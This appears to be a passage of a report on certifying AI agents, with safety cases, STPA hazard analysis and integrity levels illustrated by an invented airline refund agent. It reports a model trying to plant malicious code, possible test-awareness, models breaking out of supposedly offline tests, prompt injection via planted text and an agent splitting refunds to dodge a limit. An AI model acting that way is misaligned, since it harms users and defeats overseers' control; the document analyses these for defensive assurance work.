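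Testing the autonomy claim means looking for counterexamples, since a single unapproved payment would refute the claim that the agent never pays without approval. Testers could leave a request for approval unanswered for hours, or write in a passenger's message that the clerk has already agreed. They could also inspect the code. Feng and colleagues regard code inspection as a low-effort preliminary step because it doesn't capture how the agent and user interact. But where ordinary software blocks unapproved payments, inspecting that software probably gives better evidence than any number of interaction logs.

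If an agent decides for itself when to ask for approval, a third-party certifier has to rely on how it behaves in tests, and competent testers can disagree about what that behaviour shows. Brinsa describes a case from AISI's testing in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI and Anthropic later replayed the situation with other models. Anthropic found that its newer models started the attack in 0 to 13% of runs, compared with 83% for Mythos 5, and doubted that awareness of being tested explained the drop. AISI was less sure, because the newer models mention being evaluated far more often. The same doubt would apply to an agent that reliably asked for approval during a certifier's private tests.

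### The autonomy claim as a premise

The autonomy claim can still do useful work inside a safety case. Feng and colleagues suggest that an L3 autonomy case could help show that an agent is safe in some high-stakes contexts, because it will consult its user before acting. The safety case then needs further claims about what the consultation achieves. For the refund agent at L4, again with invented figures, the argument might look like this:

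- G1 (goal): With a clerk approving every payment, the airline wrongly pays out at most 1,000 euros in any week.
  - S1 (strategy): Argument by counting the wrong payments that the agent proposes and subtracting those that the clerks refuse.
    - G2 (goal): The agent makes no payment that a clerk has not approved.
    - G3 (goal): The agent proposes at most 40 wrong payments a week, each of at most 100 euros.
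    - G4 (goal): In any week, the clerks refuse at least three-quarters of the wrong payments.

G2 is the autonomy claim. If G2 is true but the clerks refuse nothing, the airline could lose 4,000 euros a week. If they refuse three-quarters of the wrong payments, at most 10 get through, and the loss is at most 1,000 euros. G2 is necessary because the clerks can refuse only the payments they see.

Assisted evaluation could provide evidence for G4. In the table, the clerk's approvals and refusals raised the success rate from 84% to 91%. If all the errors were wrong payments, the clerk caught 7 of every 16, well short of three-quarters. Clerks may also approve less carefully over time, so G4 looks harder to support than G2.

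G2 refers to a clerk rather than a user because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, as when a chatbot consults a specialised medical agent. The airline could therefore replace its clerks with a second agent that approves payments and keep its L4 certificate. G4 would then need completely different evidence, especially if both agents ran on the same model and tended to make the same mistakes.

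### A new tool at the same level

Suppose the airline adds a tool for refunding group bookings. A clerk still approves every payment, so the agent remains at L4, but a mistaken approval could now cost thousands of euros. Agency would increase more if somebody gave Safin and Balta's Autonomous Monitor, the agent that scans new legislation, a tool for filing official documents. The agent would go from read-only access to taking actions that are hard to undo, yet it would still be at L5 if its supervisor's role stayed the same.

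Feng and colleagues' rule would require renewal after either change, since a new tool alters the technical specifications. But at renewal the third party would check whether the agent still acts at L4 or L5, find that it does, and issue the same level again. The developer therefore has to reopen the safety case as well. In the refund argument, G3 is now false because a wrong payment can exceed 100 euros, even though G2 is still true.

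A renewal rule also depends on somebody noticing the new tool. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes an agent that is certified to write and test code and then acquires a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. Its credentials would remain valid under existing schemes, which Zhou calls "silent capability escalation". Zhou proposes that the certificate include a hash, a short code computed from the agent's complete list of tools. The system recomputes the hash whenever the agent requests access and refuses if it doesn't match the one in the certificate.

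The check is fast, taking about 97 microseconds in the basic version. For open-source tools the hash covers the code, but for closed-source tools it covers only a public description, such as the name, version and interface. The check would therefore miss a change in what a closed-source tool does if the supplier left the description the same. The hash also doesn't show whether a new tool is dangerous, so somebody still has to assess it.

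### Whether anyone should certify L5

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule out the most autonomous agents. They reviewed agent products and research, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values. For some, such as efficiency, they found both benefits and risks. For privacy, safety and security, they concluded that the risks grow as people cede control. On security, they argue that developers can limit the damage an agent does as long as they determine what code it can run, for instance by blocking communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may cause damage in a way that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" to weigh against this risk, and prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

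Mitchell and colleagues use "fully autonomous" for agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, which is different from Feng and colleagues' L5. An L5 agent that pays refunds with a fixed set of tools is not fully autonomous in this sense, while a programming agent might be, even if its user approves every run, depending on what counts as a constraint. So Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion doesn't directly rule out L5 certificates, although their general argument about ceding control is still a reason against issuing them. That argument is qualitative, and they did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

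Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but describe two exceptions. One is a task so complex that a user's interventions would introduce errors. The other is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. In both cases, the user could still switch the agent off.

The closed environment seems the better defence, but only if it is actually closed. Brinsa recounts that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a partner's misconfiguration had given it to them. A certificate for a closed environment would not have covered a connected one, but that exclusion would have protected nobody until someone discovered the connection. An L5 case that relies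 on a closed environment therefore needs evidence that the environment is isolated and a way to detect when the isolation fails. Mitchell and colleagues also call for new ways to verify that agents stay within their intended limits, so better evidence for autonomy claims would help both sides.

### Later certificates for agents

Several later proposals include more than an autonomy level in the certificate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) combines the level, the permitted actions and tools, and the longest run before a checkpoint into an autonomy envelope. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes certificates for particular tasks, so that permission to compare products would not include permission to pay for one. Both proposals would make it much harder to add a payment tool under an old approval.

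Tuan and Sanyal's "Trust Certificate" covers permissions, subject area, safety properties, regulations and autonomy level, and any change to the agent's code or model version makes it invalid. An agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios gets approval. If it passes 80 to 95%, a person decides, and the system blocks any agent that scores lower. Agents with more autonomy must face more scenarios and a higher pass mark. This comes closer to the safety claim, but a pass rate can hide the failures that matter most. For example, a refund agent could pass 95% of its scenarios and fail every one that involves a large payment.

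Their pilot also shows how hard it is to write the scenarios. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios in four ways and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. Their own method, which uses a structured description of the industry and its rules, covered 48.3% of the requirements on average. This was the best result of the four but far below the 95% required for their certificate. They also planted 25 faults in agents. The scenarios from their method detected 40% of the faults, compared with 48 to 57% for the other methods, though with so few faults the ranking may be due to chance.

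The proposals also differ on who signs the certificate. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework, includes "behavior certificates" that list an agent's permissions, and an organisation may sign these itself after an inspection. Self-signing may be enough for enforcing the organisation's own rules, but it gives outsiders no independent check.

A commercial market for independent checks already exists. According to Fortune (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its agent platforms had earned AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, after more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to plant instructions in the material the agent reads. In October, AIUC and the American accountants' body AICPA announced a joint certification, which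 they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. Developers pay for their own certificates, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The insurance gives AIUC some reason to be strict about the harms its policies cover, since it loses money when an insured agent causes them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

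AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, makes a more modest claim for certification. In its hypothetical example, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The institution deploying the agent sets limits on tools and transactions, and an independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed them. The resulting report records the findings, the residual risk and the conditions of approval. AIUC leaves the institution to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

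## Finding the hazards of an agent that uses tools

Before a tester can try to make an agent pay an unauthorised refund, somebody has to write down which refunds are unauthorised. Benchmarks for agents rarely supply such a list. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks that measure the safety or security of agents with tools. Of these, 49 give the agent no rules of behaviour, and another 19 give it only a goal whose key word is undefined, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". Only seven contain rules that a reviewer could check the agent's actions against. In one benchmark for customer-management agents, the correct response is to refuse in one task and to answer in another, although the two questions differ by only a few words. A good score on such tests shows that an agent met the benchmark designers' expectations,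 but the airline can't tell whether those expectations cover the losses it wants to prevent.

Safety engineers usually start from the harms and work back to the actions that could cause them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius argues that without one, a safety case can't give high assurance that no significant risk has been missed. Systematic methods have gaps too, but a reviewer can see where to look for them.

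### From losses to unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for finding hazards, and engineers use it widely in aviation, rail and defence. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps.

The analyst first lists losses, which are outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, and then hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The operators of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. A list for the refund agent might begin like this:

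- L-1 (loss): The airline loses money.
- L-2 (loss): A passenger goes without money that the airline owes her.
- L-3 (loss): A stranger learns a passenger's personal details.
- H-1 (hazard): The airline has paid out money that the fare rules do not allow. [L-1]
- H-2 (hazard): The airline has kept a refund that it owes past the legal deadline. [L-2]
- H-3 (hazard): A message to one passenger contains details of another's booking. [L-3]

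This list of hazards should exclude causes such as "the model misreads the fare rules". That is one of several causes of H-1, and an analyst who starts from causes can easily overlook the others. The list should also exclude "the agent behaves unsafely", since it is supposed to define "unsafe". Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the airline must not pay out money that the fare rules do not allow". The refund argument in the earlier sections dealt only with L-1.

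In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a map of which people and systems can give commands to which others and what information comes back. At the airline, managers set refund limits, clerks approve or refuse payments, the agent calls the payment tool, and the gateway moves the money. Confirmations, logs and complaints travel the other way. This step alone can expose a flaw, such as a clerk who has to approve refunds but sees only the total.

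The third step is to find the conditions in which each command would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call the result an unsafe control action and distinguish four kinds. Here they are for the agent's command to pay a refund:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example for the payment tool | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The airline has cancelled a flight and the passenger asks for her money, but the agent does not pay | H-2 |
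| The controller gives the command when it does harm | The agent pays for a flight that the passenger has already taken, or pays a second time | H-1 |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before it cancels the ticket, and the passenger flies on it anyway | H-1 |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent refunds a family of four one by one and stops after two | H-2 |

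The fourth kind applies only to commands that have a duration. A single payment has none, so the example uses a series of payments. The second payment in the table is the defeater that broke the refund argument earlier. An analyst filling in this row might have found it before the trial revealed it.

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Many explanations involve what Leveson and Thomas call the process model, the controller's picture of the thing it controls. For the refund agent, this picture is mostly the text in its context. The repeated refunds happen because the context doesn't show that a payment went through until the slow gateway confirms it.

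That scenario is hard to find with older methods because no part has broken. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the failures that could have combined to cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part can fail and what would follow. In slides on STPA, Thomas (2018) uses the 1993 crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw to show what such methods can miss. The software allowed braking only after it detected signs that the aircraft was on the ground, including a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing leg and wheels turning at 72 knots. In a crosswind the aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The wheel brakes were delayed by four seconds and the reverse thrust by nine, and two people died. The software had worked as its designers specified. Airbus later cut the load threshold to 2 tons.

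Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA instead of fault trees and FMEA for similar reasons when they analysed a coding agent inside an AI company. They found, for example, that a correct command to shut the agent down could come too late because the company's decision procedure takes time or a warning is waiting in a queue. They analysed a generic company reconstructed from public documents, so they identified this delay as a possibility but did not observe it.

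STPA takes effort, though perhaps less than you might expect from its tables. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Constraints that software can and cannot enforce

Each unsafe action also gives a constraint that forbids it. For the second row of the table, the constraint is "the agent must not pay for a flight that the passenger has taken". Software can enforce this constraint. The gateway looks up the ticket before each payment and refuses if the passenger has flown, regardless of the model's output. Hong and colleagues found that in τ²-Bench, a benchmark with a simulated airline agent, a similar rule appeared only in the agent's instructions, and the agent could cancel a flight that had already flown.

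The first row gives the constraint "the agent must pay when a passenger asks for a refund that the airline owes her". Software can check that the airline cancelled the flight and has paid nothing, but it can't reliably decide whether "so that's my holiday money gone" is a request. The same benchmark has a rule against offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a weaker rule that a program could enforce, which blocks the compensation tool until the user types the exact word "compensation". The airline could require passengers to press a "request refund" button. But a passenger who only writes a message would get nothing, so H-2 would remain for her. The airline could instead keep the original constraint and look for evidence that the model recognises requests well enough.

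The share of constraints that ordinary software can enforce probably depends on the agent. Hong and colleagues sorted the rules for the airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Software could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), including 42 of the 51 for the airline agent. Nearly all of these needed only a simple check, such as comparing the user's identity with the ticket holder's. The rules it could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. Software could enforce only 34 of the 57 medical rules, which a language model wrote because the medical benchmark had none of its own.

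Agents that had the full rules in their instructions but no software checks broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the task. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o did so in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%, and newer models probably do better. The software checks reduced this to zero, but only because they block exactly the violations that the experiment counted. The agents also completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, which is a more informative result. A blocked call returned an error message explaining the rule, which the agent could often use to find a permitted way to finish the task.

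### Rules about where information may flow

Checking each tool call separately may not prevent a harm that several permitted calls cause together. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and the agent is permitted to make each call.

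Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to anticipate such cases. They list everyone with a stake in the agent, including the other people at the meeting, and turn what each person values into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely notice, so another is a late update. They therefore require notification emails to leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent to tell every attendee promptly about a change.

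A model could still interpret "private" or "promptly" in its own way, so they rewrite the requirements as rules that a program can check:

- Event details are private to people who are not attending. Anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient may not see.
- One email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

The first is an information-flow rule. Each tool attaches labels such as "private" to the data it returns, and the labels stay with the data as the agent uses it. Before each tool call runs, a separate program checks it against the rules and then blocks it, allows it, requires a further call, or asks the user to confirm. Doshi and colleagues propose adding the labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The labels would state what a tool can do, how confidential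 its data is, and how far to trust its output. Because the check runs outside the model, an agent that has misunderstood the rule cannot bypass it.

The hard part is setting the rules. One strict option in the paper is to block all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a conflict, so this would also block the notifications that the second rule requires. Another option in the paper is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which seems more workable but needs reliable labels.

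Doshi and colleagues tested the idea only in a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic and searching for counterexamples. Without the rules, the search quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules it found none, while harmless sequences, such as rescheduling a meeting and telling the participants, were still possible. This shows that the rules can block the leak without making the agent useless, as long as the labels are correct and the run is no longer than those the search covered. They had not yet built the program that would intercept real calls, or tried the process on a range of real tools. Their example also goes from losses to requirements without using a control structure or the four kinds of unsafe action, so it doesn't test the whole of STPA.

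### Hazards that are hard to list in advance

The refund agent has a handful of tools that each do one thing, whereas an agent with a command line has a single tool that can do almost anything. An STPA table for "run a command" would have four rows, with practically endless examples in each. Hong and colleagues found no checkable rules that applied across tasks in any of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents. The false tip to the Philadelphia police illustrates the problem, because submitting a form was not on the agent's list of prohibited actions. Both Hong's and Doshi's groups therefore recommend narrow agents, which lack some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

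Attackers can also hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub where planted text led an agent to read private files and publish their contents. An analyst can't predict every sentence an attacker might write, but can identify the flow of data from private files to a public page and block it. The refund agent might read a passenger's medical certificate containing a false statement that a clerk has approved 400 euros. The gateway should therefore accept approvals only from a clerk's own login, not from text the agent passes on.

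An agent may also work around a restriction to reach its goal. The error messages that helped agents find a permitted alternative could also prompt this. Suppose the gateway refuses an unapproved refund of 80 euros, and the agent opens a second case and pays 40 euros in each. Both payments are under the limit of 50 euros, and each case has only one unapproved payment, so the agent has broken no rule. The airline could forbid second cases, but that would block only this workaround. A limit on the total that the agent can pay per booking without approval would also block workarounds that nobody has thought of.

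Further hazards appear when agents work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six ways agents inside one organisation can fail together.

| Failure mode | What happens | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's error spreads through the others | A booking agent wrongly marks a flight as cancelled, and the refund agent pays all its passengers |
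| Communication failures | Agents misread each other or lose information | The word "partial" disappears from a refund request |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents with similar models fail on the same input | Two agents misread the same fare rule |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error instead of checking it | A checking agent accepts a wrong sum because the refund agent has endorsed it |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about another's knowledge or goals | The refund agent pays on the assumption that the booking agent has cancelled the ticket |
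| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own goal, and the joint result is worse | Two agents that should close cases quickly keep passing the hard ones to each other |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias are especially relevant if the airline replaces its approving clerks with a second agent. The pair could let wrong payments through even if each agent had passed its own tests.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up written for the Australian government, extends the analysis to agents from different organisations. It distinguishes settings where one organisation governs every agent, where several organisations share a set of rules, and where agents meet with no common authority. The airline can redesign or stop its own agents, but not an assistant that a passenger uses to claim a refund. Reid and colleagues report that consumers'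 agents are starting to use companies' services, and warn that a single flaw can repeat across many copies of an agent. If thousands of passengers used the same assistant, and it found a wording that reliably produced refunds, the airline could face thousands of wrong claims in a day. Among the companies they consulted, though, deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, so there is little field experience to show how common these failures are.

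### Arguing that the list is complete enough

An assurance case that argues from a list of hazards must also claim that the list leaves out nothing important. STPA gives this claim some support. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe action "provably complete", so an analyst can check every command against all four and give a reason wherever one doesn't apply. Comparing the control structure with the agent's actual list of tools shows whether the structure is missing a command. An unsafe action that leads to none of the listed hazards suggests that the list is missing one.

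Software can do this bookkeeping. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action. A language model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why there is none. They had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 principles for running such a tool safely appeared in the result. A strong pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair only 15, although both had to fill every slot. A table without gaps is therefore only weak evidence that the analyst has found the important hazards.

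A long list of requirements is also weak evidence that the list is complete. When Hong and colleagues ran an automated STPA tool on the medical-records assistant, it produced 5,138 candidate requirements. They used a random 4% sample to keep the number manageable, and a hospital that tried to review them all would probably struggle to notice what was missing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows a checklist of typical requirements to support a claim of completeness, but an expert still has to judge whether the checklist is sufficient.

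A second, independent analysis is probably better evidence. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same sources. The overlap between two teams' lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 24, and 16 are on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, there are about 20 × 24 / 16 = 30 hazards in total. The teams found 28 between them, so about two are missing. But teams with similar training, or with the same language model, tend to miss the same hazards, and the true total is then likely to be higher.

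The argument is weakest on context, because the four kinds cover every way a command can be unsafe but not the circumstances that make it unsafe. An analyst who doesn't know that the agent can open a second case will miss the split refund, however carefully they fill in the table. The list of losses also depends on whom the analyst consulted, and one drawn up with the finance department alone might omit L-2.

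A list of hazards can also go out of date while every control still works as designed. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in the work of people and machines can combine to cause an accident. In their coding example, exceptions to the rules accumulate, somebody removes alerts that have never caught anything, and the same few reviewers face more and more code. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to confirm what the code was meant to do instead of checking it independently. A new model can change the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring still suits the old one. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking figures such as the number and age of exceptions and the time from an alert to an intervention. FRAM assumes nobody is working against the controls,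 so it would not cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to avoid them.

Carlucci and colleagues present their results as candidates, not as a complete list, and Reid and colleagues describe their 2026 selection as "selective rather than exhaustive". The airline can reasonably claim a somewhat more complete list for its refund agent, because the agent has few tools and two teams can go through every command. It would have to date the claim and reopen it after any change of model, tool or procedure. For an agent with a command line and an open-ended task, the claim may have to be only that nobody has found another hazard yet.

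## Integrity levels: how possible harm sets the evidence required

Some hazards on the airline's list deserve more effort than others. A wrong refund of 50 euros is a nuisance, but nobody can take back a message that discloses a passenger's medical certificate to a stranger. Engineers in several industries handle such differences with integrity levels, which are grades that set how rigorous development and evidence must be. In all of these schemes, the level depends on how bad the harm could be. In the automotive scheme, it also depends on whether a person could still prevent the harm, so that scheme links evidence to autonomy most directly.

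### Failure rates in industrial safety

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems with a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. It has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, compares a SIL to the weight of snow that a roof in Norway must bear. The weight depends on where the house stands, and it determines the walls and materials. Similarly, analysts set the SIL by how much a safety function must reduce the risk, and the SIL determines how engineers design, test and maintain the function.

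| Level | Chance of failure each time the function has to act | Dangerous failures per hour of use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for functions that rarely have to act, and the right-hand column is for those in frequent or continuous use. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example of the first kind, in which three pressure sensors and a controller operate two shut-off valves. A simple calculation gives one failure in 777 demands. More cautious assumptions, about faults that affect several parts at once and tests that miss some faults, raise this to one in 295, which is still SIL 2. In the simple calculation, about 90% of the valves' failure probability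 comes from causes that disable both valves together. A third identical valve would therefore help less than one might expect, as would a second agent that checks the first but runs on the same model.

These calculations cover random hardware failures. Design mistakes cause systematic faults, which reappear whenever the same conditions do. Lundteigen notes that engineers can't always include such faults in reliability figures. Software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are systematic. For systematic faults, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of specification, programming and testing that become stricter as the SIL rises.

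The owner of an ordinary control system not developed to the standard may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. The refund agent in the earlier example makes up to 20 wrong payments a week, or about one every eight hours, which is more than 10,000 times that rate. The comparison is a little unfair because a wrong refund endangers nobody, but it shows why an engineer would want the payment gateway, not the language model, to perform any safety function.

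The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The draft scope, which the British Standards Institution posted in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, divides AI software into three classes. The standard would apply to class I directly and to class II with additional requirements from another document. Class III is for technology that no known set of methods can assure adequately, which probably includes large language models. For this class, the draft applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the software. The draft also allows a person to be part of a safety system but doesn't cover human factors in detail, so it offers the airline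 little help in judging its clerks.

Lundteigen recounts that safety systems relied on electromechanical relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many specialists objected that software was harder to understand, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that any change might introduce new ones. The industry responded in 1998 with the first edition of IEC 61508. People now raise much the same objections to language models, though nobody can read a model's weights line by line as an engineer could read a controller's program.

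### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, adapts IEC 61508 to cars. Analysts take each hazard in each driving situation and grade it on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries that people probably survive) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or may be).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time or arise on almost every trip).
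- Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm) through C2 (at least 90%) to C3 (fewer than 90%).

Together these give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. The published grid happens to match a simple sum of the three numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, the hazard needs only ordinary quality management (QM). For example, an S2, E4 hazard gets an A at C1, a B at C2 and a C at C3.

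The level determines how much work the developer must do. At ASIL A, for example, the standard highly recommends tests that run every statement in the program. At ASIL D, it highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which takes many more tests. The safety assessor at ASIL D must also be independent of the department that built the product.

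### Objectives instead of a free-form argument in aviation

Aircraft makers use ARP4754B, a 2023 guideline for developing aircraft systems, to assign development assurance levels. They decide how bad the effects would be if a function failed and develop its software to the corresponding level of DO-178C. Level A is the strictest, the reverse of the automotive order.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C |
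|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, with a significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

Under DO-178C, the developer shows that the software meets each objective set for its level, and at level A somebody independent has to confirm 30 of them. The developer doesn't have to argue that meeting the objectives makes the software safe, as in a free-form safety case, because the committee that wrote the standard already made that judgement. This makes approval more predictable, but it only works for the kind of software the committee had in mind. One objective is that developers can trace the code to written requirements, and no part of a language model corresponds to a requirement such as a rule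 on partial refunds. DO-178C allows alternative methods and mentions an assurance case as one way to justify them, and an agent's developer would probably have to take that route.

The aviation levels have no separate scale for controllability, although the severity classes reflect how much harder a failure makes the crew's job. ARP4754B gives credit for independent design. If two independent parts would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, the developer may build both to level B instead of one to level A.

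### Credit for safeguards in drone approvals

An international group of aviation authorities developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drones. It is closer to the airline's decision because it grades a particular operation rather than a product. The operator works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and an air risk class from the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two classes determine a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. The SAIL sets which safeguards the operator needs, such as crew training and maintenance, and how robust each must be.

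A safeguard's robustness is the lower of two ratings, one for how much it helps and one for how well the operator has shown that it works. Low assurance requires only the operator's declaration, medium requires supporting evidence, and high requires a check by a competent third party. Suppose a flight has ground risk class 5 and air risk class b, which gives SAIL IV. A parachute of medium robustness would lower the ground risk class to 4 and the SAIL to III, but one that the operator only declares effective would lower neither. The same rule would be sensible for human approval of an agent's actions.

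The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) links evidence more directly to the human's role. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines three AI levels. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 the person and the AI work as a team, and at level 3 the AI decides and acts largely by itself. Developers must meet more objectives at higher levels. A level 2 system, for example, has to help its user keep track of what it is doing. A separate criticality grade determines how strictly developers must meet the objectives. A refund agent that waits for a clerk's approval would fit roughly into level 2. One that issues refunds unsupervised would be at level 3, for which the paper gives no detailed guidance on what evidence would suffice.

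### Grading the refund agent

ISO 26262 defines severity by injuries to people, so the airline needs its own scale. Suppose it grades a loss of up to 1,000 euros as S1, up to 100,000 euros as S2 and anything larger as S3. A leaked phone number might be S1 and a leaked medical certificate S3. There is some precedent for including money, since BSI's draft scope states that failures can have serious economic consequences and allows IEC 61508 to be used to protect equipment or products. But no standard can settle how much money is as bad as a leaked certificate. The airline has to make that value judgement, preferably with the people affected.

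Here are three hazards on the automotive grid, with invented grades for severity and exposure:

| Hazard | Severity and exposure | Clerk stops at least 99% (C1) | Clerk stops at least 90% (C2) | Nobody reliably stops it (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a wrong refund on a group booking | S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| The agent pays one wrong refund of up to 50 euros | S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| The agent sends a medical certificate to the wrong passenger | S3, E2 | QM | A | B |

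In the first row, removing a clerk who reliably catches errors raises the required level from A to C, even though the model, the tools and the bookings stay the same. The airline can also start with the evidence it has and use the table to find the most autonomy it can allow, much as ExxonMobil's procedure limits autonomy according to the agent's capability. If its evidence is only good enough for A, it may let the agent handle group bookings at L4 with a very reliable clerk, but not at L5.

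The airline could raise the cap with better evidence, or move the requirement to a component that is easier to assure. ISO 26262 grades a hazard as if the product had no safety mechanisms of its own, so the gateway's checks don't lower the required level. But the gateway can take over the requirement if it can prevent the wrong payment by itself and is independent of the model. The airline could then develop the gateway to ASIL C and the model under ordinary quality management. This would work for the rule against refunding a flight the passenger has taken, since software can enforce it. Whether a medical certificate justifies an exception is a matter of judgement, so the model would still have to meet ASIL C for that decision. Nobody has established what evidence would support a claim that a language model meets ASIL C.

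The severity grade in the second row depends on whether harm is counted per error or in total. One wrong refund of 50 euros is S1, but if the agent misreads a fare rule in all 2,000 cases in a week, the loss is 100,000 euros and the hazard is S2. Automotive analysts grade one accident at a time, even though thousands of cars may share the flaw. The total seems the better measure for an agent, which can repeat a mistake very quickly.

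This is only an illustration. The automotive grid reflects judgements about road accidents, and there is no evidence that it suits refunds. In particular, each step on the airline's severity scale represents about a hundredfold increase in losses, but the grid gives it the same weight as one step of controllability.

### Whether a clerk's approval deserves credit

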